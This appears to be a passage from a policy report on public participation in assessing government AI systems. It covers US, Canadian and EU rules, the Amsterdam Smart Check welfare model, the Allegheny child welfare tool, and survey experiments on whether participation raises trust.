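The memo requires little participation. Agencies must give users and the public a way to submit feedback, "where appropriate", and must use it in their decisions. An online form would probably be enough. The memo recommends, but does not require, more active methods such as watching people use the system or holding public hearings. Its 2024 predecessor, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, went further and told agencies to consult affected communities. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to a decade of advocacy that also produced the White House blueprint behind the DEF CON challenges.

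Agencies can be exempted from the M-25-21 safeguards in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. Pilots of limited size and length are also exempt if the officer certifies them, and people should be able to opt out of them "when possible". An agency must stop using a system that breaks the rules without an exemption. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it in court to demand a consultation.

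Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. They must also publish the result. The answers about risk give a percentage that puts the system into one of four levels. From level II upwards, the department needs a review by at least one qualified expert, who may come from a university, a non-profit organisation or another part of government. People affected by a decision are entitled to notice, an explanation and a way to challenge it.

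Consulting people outside government can help a department lower its system's risk score. The consultation earns points on a second set of questions, about precautions, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points on that set has its risk score cut by 15%. A system with a risk score of 52% would then drop from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. This gives departments a reason to consult, but they earn the same points whether participants liked the system or asked the department to abandon it.

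The European Union's rule does not apply yet. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers to carry out the assessment before using most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, which include systems for judging benefit claims. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Agencies have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change the design significantly before then.

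Under the EU AI Act, an agency will have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what could harm their rights and what the agency will do if that happens. It must also notify a supervisory authority. It won't have to consult anyone in the affected groups. Recital 96, part of the Act's non-binding explanatory text, suggests that agencies "could involve" representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

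The 2026 amendment also lets agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. These changes will save small agencies work, but they also make it easier to fill in the form without talking to anybody. CECU, a Spanish consumer organisation, had already described this danger as "tick box culture" in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025). It wants affected groups and domain experts to deliberate together, and *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory procedure for doing so. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, considers such engagement essential and adds that consulting rights bodies on the questionnaire itself could save money by bringing in their expertise early.

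Dutch welfare law is stricter about who must be heard than any of these rules. It requires every municipality to adopt rules that let benefit recipients give early advice on policy, put items on the agenda and get the information they need to take part. Amsterdam had a council for this purpose when it began building a model to detect faulty welfare applications.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Caseworkers in Amsterdam look through each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city started work on Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

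The designers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two drawbacks of this training data: caseworkers' prejudices could carry over into the model, and more than half of the cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

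In the autumn of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, later said. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and stop using age. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the algorithm disproportionate. Other reviewers, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had approved the project, and the city went ahead.

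The first bias tests came two months after the council's letter. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. But how biased it looked depended on what the testers counted. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
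|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Needed no investigation, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. It was harder on Dutch applicants on the last, since flags against them were more often mistaken. When the true rate of problems differs between two groups, equalizing one of these measures generally makes another less equal. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it involves deciding whose inconvenience matters, and benefit recipients are at least as qualified to decide that as data scientists.

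To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where investigators had found problems counted for less if the applicant was non-Western and for more if the applicant was Western, and the team did the opposite with cases that had turned out to be fine. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, but the gap for full-time parents had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

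The city also ran the same tests on its caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the old procedure was biased too, in a different direction.

Smart Check then screened about 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Its bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports could not easily explain the reversal, but thinks a higher cut-off score would have solved the excess of flags.

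The project's managers wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers, who have biases of their own, took over again, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases.

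The council's advice therefore changed the model's inputs but not the decision to test it on real applicants. In the terms used for public red-teaming, the city accepted the instrumental feedback and overruled the deliberative feedback. The pilot doesn't fully vindicate the council, because the bias that emerged in 2023 affected different people from the bias in the first tests. But the council's argument about proportionality didn't depend on which group the bias affected. The city ran all 1,600 applications through the model to look for fraud and other serious errors. If 3% were fraudulent, that is about 48 applications. De Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right that no redesign would have satisfied the council, but it isn't much use as a check if it can only approve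 projects.

The city abolished the Participation Council two months after ending the pilot. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the council system was not working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two were connected. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members. The city executive appoints the members and must inform them in good time. The executive must also expressly weigh advice that arrives within the deadline, normally six weeks, but doesn't have to follow it. Former members of the old council can't join, including those who had spent six months learning about the algorithm.

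### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its child welfare model since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a possibly neglected child, the tool searches public records on the family and estimates, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A call screener then decides whether to open an investigation. At the highest scores, the county investigates by default unless staff explicitly override it. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) distinguishes this arrangement from a recommendation.

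The county prepared more openly than most. It met with local people, published technical descriptions of the model and commissioned an ethics review. The reviewers found the tool acceptable, largely because they expected unaided screening to be less accurate. Families still could not opt out, and the county did not disclose their scores to them or their lawyers.

Families' objections went beyond the accuracy of the score. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), co-written by two of the tool's designers, reports on workshops with 83 parents, child welfare staff and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the child welfare system itself. *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022) describes later workshops in which 35 parents and workers worried that such models would worsen existing problems.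 Some proposed alternatives that needed little or no technology. Both studies concern child welfare algorithms in general, not Allegheny's tool in particular.

Call screeners found other weaknesses. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University observed and interviewed them, and learned that the county had told screeners little about how the score worked. The screeners knew things that the model did not use, such as the specific allegation and whether the caller might be an angry former partner. Their main concern was whether the child was safe that day, while the model made predictions two years ahead.

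This knowledge had measurable effects. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) compares the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the scores. The difference between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%, but the screeners reduced it to 9%. Earlier, a technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow those than correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. These results suggest that the county already employed a good group of evaluators and could have consulted them much earlier. They don't prove that the screeners were right in each case, and screeners sometimes overrode scores that were better than their own judgement.

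An outside audit by HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool unfairly labelled some families high risk. The auditors also tested whether the model needed so much data. Adding records on policing, health and education did not make it more accurate, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes. The county therefore had no measurable gain from using these sensitive records, which were about people who had often been in contact with public services, a group in which poor families are overrepresented.

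The first version of the county's tool predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the family again. Critics objected that the second prediction partly measured how readily neighbours and teachers report certain families. In late 2018 the county introduced a version that predicted only removal. The timing is consistent with criticism having contributed to the change, but does not prove it. The county also published an outside evaluation by Stanford researchers, who found a modest gain in identifying children in need of help and no consistent sign of wider racial gaps. It kept the tool and the default at the highest scores. Oregon's child welfare agency, which had built a similar tool on Allegheny's example, decided to drop it in 2022, a few weeks after the Associated Press reported the Carnegie Mellon findings. The two agencies responded differently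 to the same evidence, and neither had a duty to explain its decision to the families who had taken part in workshops.

### A procedure for NHS data

Amsterdam and Allegheny both consulted people without settling beforehand what would happen to their views. The Ada Lovelace Institute designed a procedure in 2022 that does settle it. It was for a planned national collection of medical images that the National Health Service (NHS) in England would share with companies and researchers who wanted to develop AI. Applicants would have to go through seven steps:

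1. The applicants fill in a template about the purpose of their system, whom it could help and how it could cause harm.
2. The NHS committee that controls access to the data rejects incomplete or unsuitable applications.
3. The applicants present the project at a workshop to about eight to twelve patients and members of the public, who discuss its possible harms and benefits.
4. The applicants revise their assessment in the light of the workshop.
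5. The committee reads the assessment and decides whether to grant access.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment.
7. The applicants update it as the project changes.

Suppose a company wants chest X-rays to train a model that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. In its template, it lists missed tumours as the main danger. At the workshop, a wheelchair user explains that she can't stand for an X-ray, so radiographers take hers with a portable machine. She asks whether the model has been shown such images. The company adds them to its tests and records the change. If the company ignored her instead, the committee would still see her question when it decided about the data.

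This procedure is stronger than Amsterdam's consultation because the patients speak before the company has the images, and the committee can refuse to hand them over. But the patients have no veto, and the company still writes the assessment. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that even in participatory impact assessments, the assessed organisation generally arranges the consultation and interprets what people said. A record by an independent note-taker would help, since the committee could compare it with the company's version. The procedure also covers only access to the data. A hospital that later buys the finished product would need its own assessment, because its patients and staff may differ from those the company had in mind. The institute's report sets out a design, so it can't show how often committees would refuse a project because of what patients said.

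### When the agency buys the system

Many agencies buy their AI from a vendor, which may refuse to reveal the code, the training data or the model. The agency then owes the public an explanation that it can't fully give. The agency's interests also differ from those of the people affected. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software companies, which put the needs of the police first because the police are their users.

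M-25-21 requires a federal agency to test an AI system even when it has no access to the code, model or data. The agency can, for instance, send the system questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. A benefits agency could send the vendor 1,000 old applications for which it already knows the right outcomes, without revealing them. It could then compare the vendor's flags with those outcomes to work out all four measures in the Amsterdam table. It could also let benefit recipients choose some of the cases.

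Such a test shows how often the system is wrong but not why, and it holds only for the version tested. A dishonest vendor could also treat the test cases with special care. Lighthouse Reports faced a similar risk when it evaluated Amsterdam's system, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, but they had to trust the city, which couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

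The best time for an agency to demand access is before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. But agencies and vendors have struggled to tell at which stage of a purchase the risk and impact assessments should take place, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An agency that leaves them until after the purchase has lost most of its bargaining power. Contracts can also block disclosure that the rules would otherwise require. M-25-21 directs agencies to publish their custom-made AI code where practicable, unless a contractual obligation prevents it.

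A public agency that agrees to a vendor's secrecy takes a legal risk as well as an ethical one, because courts have not always accepted that secrecy as an excuse. Teachers in Houston sued their school district because it could dismiss them over scores from a company's secret formula, which they could not check. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their constitutional claim to go to trial, and the district settled. A year earlier, however, Wisconsin's supreme court had let judges consider a secret risk score when sentencing offenders, provided the judges received warnings about its limits.

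### Are agencies more open than companies?

Public agencies differ in how readily they let outsiders examine their AI systems, so they can't be assumed to be more open than companies. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents and code in January 2023, the city complied immediately, which surprised the journalists because they had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Lighthouse Reports suspects that Amsterdam was so forthcoming because it had put so much effort into fairness. If so, the agencies that have made the least effort are the least likely to help outsiders examine their systems, even though those systems most need outside scrutiny.

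Amsterdam's openness also had gaps. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. The public register marks Smart Check as out of use, but as of its last update in September 2025, the entry still said that the model judged applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally. The pilot had contradicted this. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm but omits that the council wanted it stopped. The journalists' reports are publicly available, but a resident who relied on the official summaries would get a more favourable picture.

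State ownership of an AI system also does not guarantee that an outside body inspects it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that the United Kingdom has a regulator for official statistics, such as unemployment figures, but none that ensures the quality of public bodies' predictive models. In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to request documents from the supervisory authority, but CECU criticises the provisions on public access to the assessments.

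Outsiders have more ways to force public agencies to open up than they have with companies. A journalist can file a records request, a claimant can appeal, and a council member can question the responsible official in public. Companies that sell to the public face few of these pressures, though some publish more than they have to. The comparison below draws on the features Raji and colleagues use to compare audits in other fields, such as who selects the auditor, what the auditor may see and what must happen afterwards.

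| | Developer | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Mostly voluntary or contractual, with some legal duties for the most capable models | Administrative law, plus specific rules such as M-25-21, Canada's directive and, from December 2027, Article 27 |
| Choice of participants | The company invites them, or a public contest recruits them | The agency usually chooses; Dutch law also requires it to hear benefit recipients |
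| Access | Whatever the company grants, often only the finished product | Records requests can reach code and documents, within the limits of privacy law and vendor contracts |
| Publication | The company selects what to disclose | Canada requires publication of the assessment; elsewhere it varies and may be out of date |
| Duty to respond | Rare; the company decides which findings count | Sometimes a duty to weigh advice or use feedback, but not to follow it |
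| Remedy | Complaint, switching to another product, or a lawsuit | Often human review or appeal, and the courts |
| Power to stop deployment | The company, and regulators where the law allows | Responsible officials, elected politicians and courts; participants can only advise |

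## Whether participation raises trust in official risk assessments

Developers and public agencies that involve outsiders in an assessment usually hope, among other things, that people will believe the result. Much official guidance says that participation will have this effect, and researchers repeat the claim. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a paper on non-experts who audit public-sector AI, cites earlier work for the claim that participation can increase trust in public services.

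No published experiment seems to have tested whether participation raises trust in official risk assessments of AI. Researchers would have to show people the same assessment, tell only some of them that lay people had taken part in it, and compare how much each group trusted it. The available evidence comes from related questions, such as whether trust depends on who helps to design an algorithm, audits a company or checks an election count.

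### Trust in what, and whose trust

Participation can have different effects on people's trust in an assessment, in the body that made it and in the AI system it covers. Suppose a panel of benefit claimants tests GOV.UK Chat and reports that it often leaves out important exceptions. A reader might trust the assessment more because claimants helped to make it, trust the government more for publishing it, and trust the chatbot less. A survey that measured only trust in the chatbot would show only the decline.

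In an online experiment with 725 people, *From Participation to Trust?* (Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller, 2025) found that those who actively took part in designing a science article thought the scientist more benevolent and honest, but did not think the scientist more expert or the article more credible. If risk assessments work the same way, people who take part may become more convinced that the assessors mean well, but no surer that the findings are right.

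Results about participants' trust also can't simply be applied to non-participants, who are the audience for most official assessments. A public test may involve a few hundred people, while millions use the system. Participants see how the organisers treat them and what happens to their findings, but others may learn only that a panel existed.

Trust can also rise without good reason. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software, by ORCAA, a consultancy HireVue hired. HireVue controlled what the auditors examined, handled all communication about the results through its own public relations channels, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results. A job applicant who heard only that an outside firm had audited the software might well trust it more with little more reason to do so.

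Trust in official assessments can rise without the assessments deserving more of it. Suppose 80 of 100 assessments are sound, and people believe half of the 100 without being able to tell which are sound. If adding a sentence about public participation to each assessment raises belief to 60%, for sound and unsound assessments alike, people believe eight more sound assessments and two more unsound ones. Trust has gone up, but people are no better at telling which assessments to believe. Now suppose instead that participation makes ten of the unsound assessments sound and belief stays at 50%. People still believe 50 assessments, but 45 of them are sound instead of 40.

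### Why participation might raise trust

Research on procedural justice suggests that people will accept even an unwelcome decision if they think the process was fair, for example because it considered different views. On this theory, giving benefit claimants a say in a risk assessment helps people trust it, whatever the claimants find.

Naming independent outsiders in a report might also raise trust in it. Few readers can check a technical assessment, but most can understand that a company has a motive to go easy on itself. An outsider's name suggests that someone without that motive has examined the assessment.

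People may also identify with a panel's members. A pensioner might expect another pensioner to notice an answer that could mislead her, or trust someone from her town more than an official in the capital.

Finally, outsiders may improve the findings, and people may come to trust a body whose warnings prove correct. This takes time, because people must first see a track record, but it ties trust to the quality of the work. By contrast, a procedure that looks fair or a panel member people recognize could raise trust in a bad assessment as easily as in a good one.

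### Involving people in the design of an algorithm

The closest experiments are about taking part in building a system rather than assessing it. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys in Germany, with more than 3,000 respondents in total. Each respondent chose ten times between two algorithms, with the option of having no algorithm. The algorithms predicted burglaries or, for some respondents in the second survey, skin cancer.

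The algorithms differed in their yearly cost to each household, who could inspect them, and how many burglaries or cancers they correctly predicted. They also differed in whether stakeholders had played no part, given an opinion, or consented to the algorithm's use. The researchers used conjoint analysis, which infers from people's choices how much they value each feature.

Respondents were more likely to choose an algorithm if stakeholders had been involved, but they valued a request for opinions about as much as a request for consent. This is a problem for anyone who wants participation to give stakeholders power, because an agency could apparently gain about as much goodwill from a consultation it is free to ignore as from asking for consent.

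Involvement also counted for less than performance. In the first survey, each extra percentage point of burglaries predicted added about 0.15 to an algorithm's appeal, on a scale where a difference of *d* between two algorithms gives the better one this share of the choices between them:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Respondents valued letting the police see how the software worked about as much as predicting an extra 4.5 percentage points of burglaries. Suppose algorithm A predicts 10% of burglaries and only its maker can inspect it, while algorithm B predicts 5% and the police can inspect it. At 0.15 per percentage point, A gains 0.75 for performance and B gains about 0.68 for openness, so A would win about 52% of the choices. Respondents valued stakeholder involvement somewhat less than openness, so A would win by a wider margin if B offered involvement instead.

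König and colleagues conclude that people will give up both features for small gains in effectiveness. But these gains may not be small, since going from 5% to 10% doubles the number of burglaries predicted. The study also measured preference rather than trust, and someone might prefer the more effective tool and still want it watched closely.

People may care more about procedure when they stand to lose something. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China. Accountability mattered most to whether they saw an AI's decision as legitimate when the decision brought losses, while effectiveness mattered more when the outcome was good for them. Because a risk assessment is mainly about possible losses, the German choices may understate the value of participation in such assessments.

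*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a similar experiment about developers, in which 600 people in Singapore rated short descriptions of invented AI companies. The table gives the average rise in a company's rating compared with the least favourable description of the same feature.

| Description of the company | Rise in rating |
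|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | 1.82 |
| Sees its technology's benefits for society and uses customer feedback | 1.52 |
| Sees the benefits but does not use customer feedback | 0.69 |
| Follows international standards | 0.62 |
| Makes technology that works in a variety of complex environments | 0.14 |

Using feedback therefore added about 0.83 points by itself, more than following international standards did. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that listening to the public can make a developer look more trustworthy. But the descriptions mentioned only customers, who may not include the people a product harms. Respondents also had to accept the company's good behaviour as fact, whereas in real life they would hear about it from the company. Prissé and colleagues recruited through Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments, and think students were overrepresented.

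Performance was the strongest factor in Germany but hardly mattered in Singapore, probably because the German participants saw a figure for burglaries or cancers, while the Singaporean participants read a vague phrase about environments. How much people care about participation may depend on what else researchers tell them and how concretely they say it.

### Who should hold the system to account

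Researchers in China asked 978 people to imagine that an AI system had calculated their welfare payment and that a supervisory group could demand an explanation if something went wrong. The researchers varied whether the group consisted of citizens, experts or political leaders, and whether the AI system itself, its developer or the welfare office's staff had to answer to the group. Each respondent judged three versions of the scenario.

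People trusted the arrangement most when citizens did the supervising. Replacing the citizens with experts lowered trust by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and replacing them with political leaders lowered it by 0.12. These effects are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the citizen version would report more trust than a random reader of the expert version only about 54% of the time. Who had to answer made a larger difference, with trust 0.30 points higher when it was the office's staff than when it was the developer.

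The researchers had expected experts to do better than citizens. They suspect Chinese respondents see experts as close to the government, so the order could differ in another country. They also excluded 694 of the 1,672 people they recruited, mostly for failing to identify who held which role in the story. This makes the result harder to apply to real onlookers, because people who skim a news report about a citizens' panel may also miss who sat on it.

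The experiment found a slight preference for citizens as overseers, which fits the idea that people trust those they identify with. However, it concerned responsibility after an error, and citizens who can demand an explanation have more power than most lay testers.

### Outside auditors and election checks

A survey experiment with 3,002 people, presented in 2026, found that people viewed companies more favorably for having an AI audit, but valued a company's audit of itself less than one by outsiders. This supports the idea that visible independence builds trust. It doesn't show that involving lay people would add to that trust, since a company could satisfy the preference for outside auditors by hiring a professional firm.

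The German respondents seemed less interested in independence. They valued testing by independent experts no more than letting the organisation that used the algorithm see its general logic. The wording may partly explain this, because it gave experts who work for the government as an example of independent experts, and the police were to use the algorithm.

Elections offer a more detailed test. Many American states audit their election results by recounting a sample of ballots. In a working draft, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans about these audits. In one experiment, they told all respondents that a Democrat had won a presidential election. They also told some respondents that an audit had confirmed the result, and told some of those that the audited total differed from the original by either 0.02% or 1%.

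Telling people only that an audit had taken place did not raise their confidence. Giving them either figure slightly raised their confidence that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. This suggests that saying only that "members of the public took part" in an AI assessment may do very little to raise trust, and that publishing what they found could do more.

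In another experiment, respondents repeatedly chose which of two counties had the more reliable result. Their choices depended most on whether the audit's findings were public, and they favored counties where they were. Auditing 10% of ballots instead of 1% also helped. Whether errors affected 0, 10 or 100 ballots made no consistent difference. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials run an audit matters much more than what the auditors find, unless they find exceptionally large errors.

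That condition matters for AI because a risk assessment seldom ends with a simple answer that holds despite errors. An election audit can confirm that the right candidate won, since a hundred miscounted ballots rarely change the outcome. But if clinicians find that a fifth of a chatbot's answers are inappropriate, readers have no similar overall result that would let them set the errors aside.

Outside contractors inspired more confidence overall than local or state officials did, but Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues link this to the aftermath of the 2020 election, when Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to re-examine the count. Democrats attacked the Arizona firm as partisan. An outsider can therefore look independent to one group and biased to another, depending on who hired them. A panel of affected people could face the same reaction if a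 campaign group or the developer picked its members.

### Citizens' panels and public programmes

In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a small group of American voters studies a ballot measure and writes a statement to advise other voters. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* examined whether voters trust these panels and whether that trust matters. It found that the panels' work swayed voters and improved their knowledge beyond what a conventional voter pamphlet achieved, largely regardless of how much people trusted the panel.

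A lay panel can thus be useful to onlookers who don't particularly trust it. One result also suggested that voters trusted a panel less if they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both sides. Organisers normally regard balance as a sign of fairness, but voters may have noticed mainly that partisans had testified. A fair procedure may therefore not look fair enough to raise trust.

*Examining attitudes toward public participation across sectors* reports a 2019 experiment in the United States. The researchers described a local food assistance programme to 1,000 people and varied whether ordinary people had helped to design and run it. When the public had taken part, respondents had more confidence in the programme, including in its fairness, and thought it more efficient. The researchers had expected the time and money spent on consultation to make it seem less efficient. Respondents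 also took account of performance ratings from a credible source, so participation did not replace evidence of results.

A South Korean experiment with 86 students tested whether participation protects trust in a government when its project fails. The students read about a town that turned unused land into a park. In some versions, officials consulted citizens and changed the plan in response. The project then either finished on time and within budget or ran years late and over budget. Consultation raised trust in the officials on average, but it made no significant difference among students who read about the failure. With about 20 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it provides no evidence that a citizens' panel would limit the loss of trust when an AI system goes wrong.

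Real panels have produced no clearer answer, though they have become more common in Germany, which held an average of six citizens' assemblies a year in the 2010s and nearly 30 a year between 2020 and 2023. Settles writes in *Trust Issues* that people often recommend participation as a remedy for declining trust in democracy, but that the evidence is mixed.

### Lessons from environmental assessment

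Environmental agencies have involved the public in official risk assessments for decades. The US National Research Council reviewed the results in 2008. One chapter of the review, *Context*, compares participation in assessing risks with participation in deciding what to do about them, and concludes that success depends on much the same factors in both.

The review cites a study of global environmental assessments in which those that involved stakeholders more also seemed to have more influence. That influence depended on whether people found an assessment scientifically credible, legitimate and relevant to their decisions, and the study concluded that participation fosters all three. The study has an advantage over the survey experiments because it covers real assessments that people could use. But nobody assigned participation at random, and a well-funded assessment with capable leaders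 can consult more widely and would probably have been more influential anyway. The review found few careful comparisons of similar assessments with different amounts of participation.

A single case is hard to interpret, as a large American assessment of climate change shows. The assessment brought scientists and citizens together, and participants gave it the equivalent of a high C or a low B for producing sound information. Many thought it was a good idea but that its budget was too small. There was no similar assessment without the public to compare it with, so nobody can tell whether participation raised or lowered that grade.

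The review is more persuasive on how participation can improve findings. Some people are exposed to far more of a chemical than others because of their work, customs or diet. If a family eats fish from a polluted river every day, an assessor who relies on national averages will underestimate the danger to them. A presidential commission recommended consulting such communities early, so that assessors need fewer default assumptions. An assessment corrected this way deserves more trust, even from people who never hear about the consultation.

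The council also warned agencies against inviting the public into a process that cannot affect the decision. The chapter adds that the more agencies share responsibility for an issue, the harder it is to get them to commit to how they will use the results. The same could easily happen with AI when one body tests a system, another buys it and a third runs it.

The review gives some reason to think that environmental lessons could apply to AI. It found that participation worked about equally well across subjects as different as toxic waste, water and climate change, and that the design of the process mattered much more than the subject. However, AI systems change faster than environments such as rivers, so people may have less time to learn whether an assessor's past warnings were right.

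### Companies and public agencies

No experiment seems to have compared how the same participation affects trust in a company's AI system and in a public agency's. The food experiment comes closest. It varied whether a government body, a non-profit or a business ran the programme, and respondents showed no bias for or against any of them. But people may see a local food programme very differently from an AI company.

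In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,198 Americans in late 2021 and early 2022 to imagine that either their local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or look for misconduct by officers. Trust that the agency would use the tool responsibly was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI on a five-point scale. Support for the plan was only 0.07 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, people can have more trust in the agency using a system without supporting the system much more.

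Republicans trusted the local sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the FBI slightly more. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether participation helps agencies more than companies, but it suggests that people bring their existing loyalties to any new arrangement. The German data also suggest this. A separate analysis of the 2,661 people in the second survey found that trust in the organisation using an algorithm strongly affected whether they accepted it, and that the algorithm's performance mattered much less.

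In experiments on AI in public services, including decisions on parking permits, people found a system more acceptable and its procedure fairer when no private company was involved. They also responded well to accuracy and a right of appeal. An agency that buys its AI from a company might therefore start with less trust than one that builds its own, and have more to gain from credible outside testing, though nobody has yet tested this inference.

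Polls show what people say they want, which isn't the same as what would change their trust. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own systems. Respondents could evidently pick more than one option. The support for independence fits the audit experiment, but the 72% figure is for testing by experts, not by lay people.

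*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. In the survey, 78% of respondents rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10, including 48% who rated it 10.

The respondents agreed much less about who should be in charge. When the researchers asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some of these respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The list didn't include a citizens' panel,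 so we can't tell whether they would have trusted one.

### When trust falls

Participation can lower trust in a system by revealing its faults, and that is often a good result. Some of the Korean graduates who got chatbots to insult people like themselves said they would trust chatbots less, and they had good reason to, because they had seen the insults firsthand. A company that measures success by how favourably testers speak of the product afterwards would count this as a failure.

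Openness can also reduce trust in the organisation. König and colleagues cite studies in which transparency lowered trust in government, possibly because it prompted people to think about problems they had not considered. If the problems are real, the government didn't deserve the trust it lost. If people mistake an ordinary error rate for a scandal, the loss is unfair, and a comparison with the previous system, like Amsterdam's, would help.

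People can also lose trust because their advice was ignored. Amsterdam overruled its Participation Council, but the members had distrusted the welfare algorithm from the start, so their later objections don't show that being overruled lowered their trust further. To test that, someone would have had to ask them the same questions before and after the decision. Losing trust for this reason can be justified even if the agency turns out to be right about the technology, because participants have learned how much their advice counts.

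Trust doesn't always fall when it should. When Schiff and colleagues told some respondents that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to make full use of its AI tool, this had no effect on their trust that the agency would use it responsibly. The German respondents who saw algorithms that caught 5% to 15% of cases were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw algorithms that caught 85% to 95%. People seem to compare the options in front of them without a clear idea of what would be good enough. An agency therefore can't take public confidence as proof that its assessment is sound.

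### Earning the trust

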